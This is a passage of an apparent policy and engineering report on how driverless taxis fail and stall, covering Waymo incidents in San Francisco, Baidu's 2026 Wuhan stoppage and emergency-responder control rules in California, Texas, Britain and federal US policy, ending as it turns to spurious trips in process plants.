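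Judging whether 70 is enough also requires knowing how often cars ask for help. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey opened an inquiry into remote assistance at seven driverless car companies. In a letter to NHTSA the next month, Markey (2026) reported that the companies had refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that information, the inquiry doesn't settle whether 70 is enough. Markey accepted that remote staff may be an important backup, but asked the agency to investigate.

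Waymo told Markey that its assistants had never driven its cars remotely on US roads. The cars can also reject the assistants' advice (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). This limits the damage a mistaken or malicious assistant can do, but it also means that some stalled cars will not move until a person reaches them, however many assistants are on duty.

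### Waymo's defense and its fixes

Waymo argues that the outage was exceptional, that its cars handled most dark traffic signals correctly, and that the cars that waited did so out of caution. The city's emergency managers had told residents to stay at home, and human drivers were also causing jams. At the city hearing on March 2, Waymo apologized for the disruption and took responsibility for "communication gaps". But it had told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in its current rulemaking.

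The claim about caution is true but incomplete. None of the accounts of the blackout describes a Waymo car hitting anyone at a dark junction, and a fleet that drove through without checking might have done so. But Waymo designed the checks for a small fleet and kept them as it grew. A blackout in San Francisco was also foreseeable, since city agencies had named power cuts that affect traffic signals as a risk in 2023.

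Waymo has described two main technical fixes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. In the queue example, marking the region increases Z, the driving time between requests, and an early alert gives Waymo time to reduce N by parking cars. Both fixes should work well in another blackout.

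Waymo's representatives said at the hearing that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents and could add more assistants as demand rose, but they could not say how many people it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, which might have kept a car out of Grant Avenue. Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing.

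### July 4, 2026: flat batteries

The next large stall in San Francisco, on July 4, 2026, had a different cause. Crowds had come to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), relaying NBC News, attributed the cars' drained batteries to heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. Tow trucks had to remove several cars. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show. The mayor wrote to the state's transportation secretary that stationary cars had blocked key streets and trapped Muni shuttles. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) described people getting out of their cars to yell at the empty Waymos.

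Neither of the December fixes helps a car with a dead battery, which needs a tow even if a remote assistant answers within seconds. Gazetteer SF reported that some of the cars blocking roads still had charge, so batteries were not the whole problem. The president of the firefighters' union described another problem, which is that cars travel in a long line and the ones behind turn into "paperweights" when the first does not know what to do. Cruise's cars jammed in much the same way in North Beach in 2023.

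The battery failures look more avoidable than the December stalls, because a car can measure its own charge more easily than it can tell whether a chaotic junction is safe. The date of the fireworks was also known in advance. A car could keep enough energy in reserve to reach a parking space, and head for one before the reserve runs low. This is the same limited fail-operational ability that a car needs after a sensor fault.

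### November 18, 2026: floodwater

During the storm of November 18, 2026, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20am in front of a manhole that was spouting water. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car was blocking one of the few passable lanes. A bystander who filmed it said the lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Other Waymo cars apparently stalled on the same street.

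A passenger who had been in a Waymo car for an hour and a half posted that it had pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach the company's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, Waymo had too few people in rider support as well as in remote assistance, which is a separate service.

Both cars were responding to the same hazard, and stopping for it is often right. In May 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven onto a flooded road and got stranded, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company was updating its software to detect such roads. Software that recognizes water more quickly may also stop more often for water shallow enough to cross. That might explain why the car on Oak Street stopped, though there is no direct evidence for it. The passenger's car had a better fallback state, because each time it pulled over it delayed its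 rider but left the lane open, while the car on Oak Street held up everyone behind it.

Waymo had been tracking the storm and had already scaled back its fleet, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). As in December, it paused the service when cars were already in the way. It told riders about the pause shortly after 11am, at least 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street.

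Waymo handled a later storm better by pausing service before the worst of the weather. On Sunday, November 22, 2026, it announced that it would stop service across the Bay Area at 4am on Monday, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. It had also paused service in response to a flash flood warning on December 25, 2025, five days after the blackout. Pausing early keeps cars parked at their depots, where they don't block anyone. People who rely on the service lose it for a while, but that matters less when the city is asking everyone to avoid nonessential travel.

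Waymo can pause early only if it has warning. The December blackout came without warning, and so would the major earthquake San Francisco has been planning for, which could also start fires and close evacuation routes. Hundreds of cars would already be on the streets when it struck, and they would need to get out of the way without waiting for a person to respond to each one.

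## Baidu's robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a large city in central China. They belonged to China's biggest robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which is run by the internet company Baidu and had hundreds of cars in the city. Police received the first calls at 8:57pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The figure of 100 comes from a traffic police officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

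TechNode (2026) reported that some of the Wuhan cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways, with their hazard lights flashing. Cruise's cars, which stalled together in 2022 after losing contact with a server, had stopped on city streets.

### Inside the cars

Lu Guanggu was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped abruptly. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that the app still showed his trip as active and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by.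 Reuters reported that other passengers hesitated to get out for similar reasons. Apollo Go offered Lu a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth about $3 each.

The help button worked much better for some passengers than for others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car displayed a message that the driving system was abnormal and staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said it was fine to get out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes another passenger who pressed the button several times, but the system ended the call each time. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and rescue staff were still slow to come.

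*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that an Apollo Go customer service representative told City News Service they knew of no widespread fault and could only look into a case if given a vehicle number. With so many cars stopped at once, calls probably arrived faster than people could answer them, as happened to Waymo in the December blackout.

### Collisions on the expressway

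Police said nobody was injured and passengers got out safely, but several outlets reported rear-end collisions. Wang mentions online videos of them, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes a clip that appeared to show a highway collision. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that cars stranded on the Third Ring Road, some for more than 30 minutes, had caused crashes behind them. None of these reports gives an official count. Some collisions very probably happened, which is compatible with the police statement because many rear-end collisions damage only the vehicles.

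A car that stops in a lane is far more dangerous on an expressway than on a city street, mainly because of speed. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared. The stopping distance d, in meters, from a speed of v meters per second is

d = 1.5v + v²/12.

This gives stopping distances of about 27 meters at 40 km/h and 75 meters at 80 km/h. If a truck changes lanes and reveals a stationary robotaxi 50 meters ahead, the driver behind the truck stops with 23 meters to spare at 40 km/h, but at 80 km/h hits the robotaxi at about 62 km/h. Hazard lights give more warning, but from a distance drivers can't easily tell whether a car is stationary or just slow.

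The risk also grows the longer a stopped car stays in the lane. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and that one driver in 10,000 fails to brake or swerve in time. A car that stays for 30 minutes is then in the way of 500 vehicles and has about a 5% chance of causing a crash, so 20 such cars would cause one on average. If the real rates are anything like these, an evening without injuries is only weak evidence that the stops were safe.

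On a city street, a passenger can usually walk away from a stalled car, and the main harm is delay to other people. Elevated expressways often have no sidewalk and little or no shoulder, and a recovery crew has to get through the jam the car has caused. The most serious danger there is a crash, the one harm covered by the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition. Stopping in a fast lane is therefore a poor fallback even if the only goal is to avoid collisions.

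### What is known about the cause

Wuhan's police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause. On April 2, an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation was under way and the authorities would publish its conclusions. In late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go still had not explained what went wrong or what it had changed.

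The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at the same time. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the stoppage, states as fact, without giving evidence, that the cars lost their cloud connection and that this triggered a programmed stop in the lane.

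A lost connection to the servers seems the most likely cause, and the passengers' accounts offer some support for it. Staff and the automated voice both blamed the network, and Lu's car drove off the carriageway after the SOS system responded, so it could still drive at that point. At least one SOS call connected within seconds, which suggests that the mobile network was working in that part of the city and that the trouble was in Baidu's own systems. But a fault on board remains possible, because a restart could have cleared a software fault in Lu's car, and customer service agents may have been repeating a stock explanation.

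| Possible cause | What the car could still do | What would keep it out of the traffic lane |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network failure | Drive itself, without remote help | Permission to drive to a safe place without a connection; a second mobile network |
| Failure of Baidu's servers | Drive itself, without remote help | Permission to drive to a safe place without a connection; backup servers |
| Fault in the driving software of many cars | Perhaps only brake | A backup computer running different software; updates that go to a few cars first |

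### Driving on without a connection

If the cars lost only their connection, they made false stops, because they could have kept driving safely at least as far as an exit. In that case, a server fault triggered the stops, but Baidu's choice of fallback state left the cars in the fast lane.

Making a car stop when it loses its connection is understandable. Some Chinese cities require remote supervision, and a company might conclude that a car nobody is supervising should not be moving. Jiangmen, for example, requires at least one remote safety officer for every three cars, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules. Wuhan's requirements may have been different.

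Stopping at once is still hard to justify on an expressway. Suppose a car loses its connection two kilometers before an exit, which it would reach in two minutes at 60 km/h. If it normally needs remote help once an hour, there is about a 97% chance that it will get off the expressway without needing any. Otherwise, it may have to stop in its lane, as the Wuhan cars did.

This argument assumes that the driving system is working properly and can detect when it is not. During those two minutes, staff also cannot order the car to stop if it starts to malfunction. A car without a connection should therefore go to the nearest suitable place and wait, rather than finish its trip.

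A fault in the driving software may leave the car unable to reach the exit. A second computer could steer it to the shoulder, but would be little help if it ran the same faulty code. The cause, which has not been published, therefore matters to other companies. If the servers failed, those companies should check what their own cars do when a connection drops. If an update failed, they should check how they release updates and whether their backup computers are independent.

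### The permit freeze and the return to Wuhan

Chinese regulators responded by halting the industry's expansion, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. It reported that three national agencies met in April with officials from cities that have robotaxis or pilot projects, and asked local governments to carry out full safety reviews and improve their monitoring. China also suspended new licenses for Level 4 vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities. The ministries did not respond to requests for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

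Regulators had also frozen permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. In 2026, Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said that their existing services were running normally. The 2026 freeze limited how many more cars could be affected by another stoppage, but any improvement to the cars already on the road depended on the safety reviews.

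The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits then resumed gradually in some cities. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Without a published account of the Wuhan fault, outsiders cannot judge whether the review dealt with it.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on April 1 that the company was suspending rides across Wuhan. In early July, residents began posting videos of its cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. Most of the fleet was still sitting under covers in out-of-the-way parking lots on July 9, according to 数智研究社. By early August, people could book rides in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang.

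The service was still patchy when FintecDaily described it on September 5. Users in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. The restarted service avoided the busy center and ran mostly on suburban roads with simpler traffic. Another stall there would probably block fewer people, but using quieter roads does not improve how the cars handle a lost connection.

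### New rules on where a car must stop

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. Xinhua reporter 唐 (2026) explains in *读懂自动驾驶系统安全新国标* that a Level 4 car carrying out its minimal risk response must move to a safe area and stop where it does not obstruct traffic, while a Level 3 car must move to the side of the road. These requirements are stricter than SAE's J3016, which allows a stop in the lane, and they treat obstruction as a harm in its own right.

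In February 2026, six weeks before the stoppage, China's industry ministry had already published a draft under which a Level 3 car would pull over somewhere that does not hinder traffic if its driver failed to respond, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

The June draft of the standard also addressed lost connections. According to 数智研究社, a car must rely on its own systems to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a Level 4 system must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. If cars comply, a server failure alone should no longer leave them stopped on an expressway. But the draft gives models that already have approval until August 1, 2028 to comply, more than two years after the Wuhan stoppage.

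A proposed revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law could give manufacturers a further incentive. 吴 (2026) reported in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* that manufacturers or importers would answer for traffic violations committed while the automated system is driving, and would have to prove any claim that the system was not to blame. The draft also forbids vehicles stopped temporarily on the road from obstructing others. If this rule applies to stalled robotaxis, a stoppage of 100 cars could count as 100 violations.

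Shanghai has gone further on recovery. Under rules in force since October 30, 2026, a driverless test or demonstration car must carry out a minimal risk response, and its operator must send staff to an immobilized car within 15 minutes. This requirement is sensible for one broken-down car but would be very hard to meet in a simultaneous stop on the scale of Wuhan's. If each crew could deal with only one car in that time, the operator would need 100 crews on call, all driving into the traffic jams its cars had caused. Building cars that can leave the road by themselves would be much cheaper.

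## Giving police and firefighters authority over driverless vehicles

Police officers and firefighters on their way to an emergency are often the first people to deal with a stalled robotaxi. An officer can tell a human driver to move, or can take the keys. Lawmakers in several places have been writing rules to give responders a comparable way to control a car with no driver.

The rules cover four powers. Responders may order a vehicle to stop, order it out of an area or move it by hand, and a public body may penalize the company afterward. These powers can work against each other. Ordering a car to stop helps if it is driving toward a fire hose, but if it is already in front of the fire engine, the order keeps it there. An order to leave an area works best before the crews arrive, and only on a car that can still drive. Moving a car by hand can work even when its software can't handle the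 situation, but it takes a firefighter away from the fire. A penalty comes too late to clear the street, though it may lead the company to block fewer streets in future.

### How a crew moves a stalled car

In February 2026, SFMTA described to state regulators the steps San Francisco firefighters take to move a driverless car. They start with hand signals. If these don't work, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. The company's staff then try to move the car remotely, and if they can't, they may release it for a firefighter to drive away.

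Hand signals fail when a driverless car does not recognize them or is following some other rule. In Austin in March 2026, police and firefighters waved at a group of Waymo cars through several traffic light cycles. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that fire engines have ended up nose to nose with Waymo cars that detected the siren and stopped. Stopping for a siren is usually right, but on a narrow street it can block the emergency vehicle. Companies also have good reason to make their cars cautious about following hand signals, because anyone can give them.

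Contacting the company only works if somebody answers, and during the December 2025 blackout one call to Waymo's hotline took 53 minutes. Firefighters can also report a problem by scanning a QR code on a Waymo car, but Elias said this works only some of the time. Even a prompt answer may not clear the road quickly. On Nueces Street in Austin, a car took at least a minute to leave even though an officer was talking to Waymo through its speaker.

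Remote repositioning needs a working data link and a car that can drive and will accept the advice.

The remaining option is to drive the car by hand, which requires a steering wheel and someone who can get in and knows what to do. When Cruise's cars stalled near a music festival in 2023, a police officer drove one away but could not drive the others. Some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds such cars, and in July 2026 NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 a year commercially for two years, according to Fischer (2026) in *Green Lights and Red Flags*.

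The delays also add up when a crew takes the steps one after another. Suppose firefighters wave for 30 seconds, wait 30 seconds for an answer, give remote staff a minute to understand the scene and try to move the car, and then take another minute to drive it away themselves. The process takes three minutes even though every step went fairly well. A crew could save time by contacting the company while still waving, and by asking for manual control immediately if the car is blocking an engine.

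Firefighters are most likely to need to move driverless cars when they have the least time to do it. In the 24 hours that included most of the December blackout, San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls for service, compared with a daily average of 507. One of its crews also had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation that day.

### What California requires

California has the most detailed rules. Assembly Bill 1777 became law in September 2024, and its emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026. AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) contains the full text. The DMV's supporting regulations came in April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, adds civil penalties starting July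 1, 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the signed version.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Sanction | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line and voice link in the car (AB 1777) | An official calls | A person answers within 30 seconds | The DMV cannot renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies | Vehicles with a human operator aboard; heavy trucks need no voice link |
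| Access to manual controls (AB 1777) | An emergency | None | Same as above | Vehicles with a human operator aboard or no such controls; heavy trucks |
| Order to leave or avoid an area (AB 1777 and DMV rules) | An official sends an emergency message | The company directs its fleet within two minutes | The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit | Vehicles with a human operator aboard |
| Notice of noncompliance (AB 1777) | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation by a car driving itself | The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours | No fine | None listed |
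| Sending a technician (SB 1246, from 2028) | A car is stuck or in the way, or an official asks for help | The company sends someone immediately | Up to $5,000 per violation | A court may take account of causes outside the company's control |
| Interfering with responders (SB 1246, from 2028) | A commercial driverless vehicle obstructs an emergency operation | 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician | Up to $10,000 per vehicle | Same as above |

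The person who answers the emergency line must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. AB 1777 requires an answer within 30 seconds but sets no deadline for moving the car. If the law had applied in Austin, Waymo could have answered in time on Nueces Street and still blocked the ambulance for a minute or more.

AB 1777 gives "law enforcement and firefighters" access to the manual controls but does not mention ambulance crews. Any first responder can use the phone line, but a paramedic whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi may have to wait for a police officer to drive it away. The omission probably makes little difference in cities where the fire department runs the ambulances. Elsewhere it looks like an oversight that would be easy to fix.

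Heavy trucks get a more generous exception. Commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, other than those that carry passengers, need neither the voice link nor accessible controls, though their operators must still staff the phone line and obey orders to clear an area. Exempting trucks from manual control makes some sense because few firefighters can safely drive a large truck. Exempting them from the voice link makes much less sense, because a truck stopped across a freeway ramp is harder to get around than a taxi. The DMV can fill the gap with its own rules.

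### Clearing an area electronically

An "emergency geofencing message" is an order to clear an area, identified by its address, junction or coordinates. Under the DMV's regulations, driverless vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter until the incident is over.

The rule gives the company two minutes to pass on the instruction but sets no deadline for the cars to leave. If the area extends 300 meters from a fire, a robotaxi next to the fire needs 72 seconds to drive out at 15 km/h. If the company uses its full two minutes, the car leaves the area about three minutes and 12 seconds after the official sends the message. On December 20, 2025, the first fire crew reached Grant Avenue in San Francisco four minutes after dispatchers sent it. With the same timing, a company messaged when the crew was dispatched would have cleared the street with less than a minute to spare, and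 only if every car could drive.

One Waymo car apparently could not obey the city's messages to avoid the Grant Avenue fire. The city sent them at 5:32pm and 5:37pm, but at 5:43pm the car was fully blocking the street. An order to leave does not help a car that is still waiting for permission to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, as many were that evening. For the order to work reliably in a blackout, it would have to count as that permission, or at least put the car at the front of the queue for it.

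SB 1246 will also require companies to acknowledge these messages within two minutes. This is useful because a dispatcher who gets no acknowledgment can send the crew another way.

### Notices and penalties

Before AB 1777, California police had no practical way to ticket a driverless car. They can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", for example when a car fails to yield to an ambulance. The notice goes to the company, which can contest it. It does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe.

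Critics object that the law attaches no specific consequence to a notice, Land Line reported. Phil Ting, the bill's author, replied that the DMV could use the data to adjust permits. In *Driverless cars can now get citations*, from ABC7 San Francisco, Koopman, who analyzed the Cruise crash, saw some merit in this. He said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that simply keeping score might be enough to motivate it. That is plausible as long as the DMV acts on the notices, because a company will learn to ignore them if they never affect its permit.

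SB 1246 gives cities a way to seek larger sums. It also fills a gap that Conklin (2026) describes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, a piece for the association of California cities. Companies had no duty to send anyone to a car blocking the road, which could leave local crews to deal with it.

The 30-minute penalty will not cover most of the incidents that firefighters complain about. The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician. Under the law, officials should ask for one once remote staff have failed to solve the problem. On December 20, city staff first asked Waymo at 5:28pm to move a car that was delaying an ambulance. If the law had been in force, and if that call had counted as a request for a technician, the penalty could have applied from 5:58pm. If somebody moved the car before then, Waymo would have owed nothing under this provision,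 even though the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. It might still have owed up to $5,000 for failing to send a technician immediately.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The office of its author, Senator Dave Cortese, promised in the press release *No Driver, No Oversight* that responders would have a company representative on site within 10 minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the deadline ignored geography and traffic. It also opposed requiring at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, arguing that a ratio doesn't account for how often cars need help. The final law has neither provision. It instead requires the DMV to publish guidelines on response times that allow for factors such as location, traffic and fleet size.

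The queue calculation for the December blackout showed that Reason Foundation was right about the ratio. The signed law addresses staffing more directly by requiring companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request. They must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect. The staffing requirement has an exception for mobile network failures outside the company's control. If software or communications problems immobilize many cars at once, the company must tell local dispatchers where the cars are.

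The penalties are small for a mass failure. SFMTA inferred that somebody collected the car after as many as 64 of the stoppages on December 20. If all 64 cars had obstructed responders for more than half an hour after a request, which is very unlikely, the maximum penalty would have been $640,000, or roughly $213 for each of the about 3,000 cars Waymo had. Restricting a permit affects the whole business at once and is probably a much stronger incentive.

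In July 2026, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan said she was preparing legislation to recover the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. Such a charge could apply to a five-minute blockage that SB 1246 would not cover. By that month, the city's fire department had 31 internal reports of incidents involving driverless cars.

### Texas and Britain

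Texas relies on licensing more than on deadlines. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new regulations would require licenses, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. They build on SB 2807, a 2025 state law that requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The company must also file a plan that explains to responders how to communicate with it and get a vehicle off the road. The state can suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. The licensing requirement doesn't cover private use, and SB 2807 has no equivalent of California's 30-second deadline.

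A plan would have helped with only part of the trouble in Austin on March 1, 2026. At the junction, a well-rehearsed procedure for contacting Waymo might have saved several minutes. On Nueces Street, a quicker handover to manual driving would have been more useful. Austin could not require a quicker handover, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for each journey in which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act extends police stop and seizure powers to self-driving vehicles, and regulators can issue compliance notices and fines or withdraw permission to operate. Different rules apply when a person aboard is ready to take over, and that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle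 drives itself. The Act leaves response times to regulations. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act requires ministers to consult the emergency services likely to be substantially affected before granting a robotaxi permit. San Francisco's experience suggests that this is the right time to consult them. SFMTA told regulators that companies work best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. It asked California to require companies to write emergency plans, discuss them with the affected agencies and test them in joint exercises.

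### The federal letter and its follow-up

The US government has so far relied mainly on pressure. NHTSA (2026) sent developers a letter on July 8, 2026, in which its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, listed cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines and even jail, and he rejected the industry's habit of treating emergency scenes as rare "edge cases".

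The letter did not name a company or set a performance standard. It told developers to expect to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July. It also called the inability to respond properly a "functional insufficiency", and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds that a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. The letter could therefore be a step toward a recall, although the agency would still have to prove its case against a particular system.

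On July 30, NHTSA opened a public docket to help it update its 2017 guidance, on topics including interactions with emergency responders and remote assistance. This guidance is also not binding, but a bill introduced that month by Representative Kevin Mullin of California would create binding requirements. As Fischer describes it, the bill would require a hotline with a 30-second response standard within 90 days of enactment and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support responders. Officials could order vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. Violations would carry civil penalties.

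A national standard would spare fire departments from learning a different system in each state, but a weak one could displace stronger local rules. In a July 22 letter, the transportation secretary asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws to avoid a "patchwork".

### When a car fails to stop

A car that ignores an order to stop can be more dangerous than one that blocks the road. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol traffic break.

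In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic behind it, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Nobody waves at individual cars or sends them a message. The lane next to the patrol car may briefly look open, and software that mistook the patrol car for an ordinary slow vehicle would try to pass. This is one possible explanation for what the Waymo car did.

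Obeying a traffic break carries very little risk because everyone else is slowing down too. The robotaxis that halted in Wuhan's fast lanes were in danger because the traffic around them kept moving. Stopping on an open freeway is reckless, but it may be the only safe choice on the same stretch ten minutes later, when there are people on foot ahead. A car therefore has to recognize the patrol car's maneuver as an order and cannot rely on a general preference for stopping or driving on.

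The DMV had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action after Waymo cars drove into construction zones on May 18, but these measures evidently did not solve the problem. The November order applies until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. It took effect within days of the new incidents, while a city that sues under SB 1246 will have to wait for a court. But the order may move longer trips to city streets, where robotaxis are more likely to meet an ambulance.

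### Objections to responder control

Learning to operate the cars takes time that crews could spend on other things. If a department has 1,500 firefighters and each spends an hour a year on each of four companies' vehicles, the training takes 6,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. AB 1777 requires manufacturers to provide the training, but firefighters still have to attend. The best solution is to standardize the controls so that one lesson covers every car. SB 1246 takes a step in this direction by having a state commission write uniform training requirements and certify each company's material. For cars with no steering wheel, remote staff will have to be able to put the car in neutral, or move it or switch it off as an official directs. Pushing a car takes little training but requires a fairly flat road.

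Liability is less settled. If a firefighter takes over a robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the company will blame the firefighter, and the city may answer that the car should not have been there. Neither California law has a specific rule for this case. The recorder that California requires in every driverless car only has to store sensor data from before a collision if the car was driving itself, so it may have no data from this crash. A sensible rule would make the company pay for ordinary mistakes by responders who had to move its car, leave the city liable for reckless ones, and require the car to keep recording after the handover. Without such a rule, some crews will hesitate to move a car even when the law allows them to.

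Impersonation is a more serious concern. AB 1777 allows an official to send an area order by any "commonly available" means of communication, and it does not require the company to check who sent it. People can already stop one robotaxi by standing in front of it, but a forged order could affect hundreds. Officials who want to send these orders must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to give them what they need. The company could use that process to issue them credentials for verifying later orders.

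How much checking an order needs depends on what it tells the cars to do. Let q be the share of orders that are fake, B the benefit of obeying a genuine one and C the harm from obeying a fake. Obeying without a check is worthwhile if (1 − q)B is greater than qC, which is the same as

q < B/(B + C).

Suppose B is 50. If a fake order to leave a few blocks causes only detours, C might be 1, and obeying makes sense unless more than 98% of such orders are fake. If a fake order halts cars on a freeway, C might be 1,000, and obeying makes sense only if fewer than about 5% are fake. A company can therefore clear the blocks first and call the dispatch center afterward, but it should verify an order to halt cars on a freeway before obeying.

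These rules barely mention passengers' rights. The US Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that when police stop a car, they seize its passengers as well as its driver, so a passenger can challenge the stop. The same reasoning should protect someone in a robotaxi. AB 1777 lets police use the manual controls only in an emergency, but it sets no explicit test for when an official may ask remote staff to immobilize a car. An officer might use the hotline to hold a rider for questioning. Constitutional limits would still apply, but they are easier to enforce if there is a record of who gave the order and why. SB 1246 will require companies to keep records of how they respond to officials' requests, which could expose misuse if the companies also record the reason for each request.

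Even honest officials will make mistakes, such as drawing an area too large, forgetting to lift an order or halting a car that should have kept going. AB 1777 requires each area order to include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, but it doesn't limit the area's size or extensions. Mullin's 72-hour maximum is a useful backstop, though far longer than most fires last. Orders that lapse after an hour or two unless somebody renews them would cause less trouble.

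Responders who are unsure whether to halt a driverless car or tell it to leave should generally tell it to leave, because a mistaken order to halt can create the blockage that the rules exist to prevent, while a mistaken order to leave usually just delays riders. But a car that has just hit someone, or that has people or hoses close to its wheels, should stay put.

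## False shutdowns and restarts in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have protective equipment that can shut them down automatically. A sensor measures something such as pressure, a small dedicated computer called a logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes if the reading is too high. These parts form a safety instrumented system, and engineers call the shutdown a trip. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) describes a pipeline that can withstand 139 bar at one end but only 48 bar at the other. If at least two of its three pressure sensors read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow by itself.

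A false stop, which the industry calls a spurious trip, is a trip that happens when nothing is wrong. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes the faults that cause spurious trips as "safe failures" because they leave the plant stopped, but that label understates the risk. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of slides based on a reliability textbook, Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a false trip can strain equipment and make an accident more likely during the restart. It can also cause an accident directly. For example, if the outlet valve of a vessel closes by mistake, the vessel may keep filling.

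### What a sudden shutdown does to a plant

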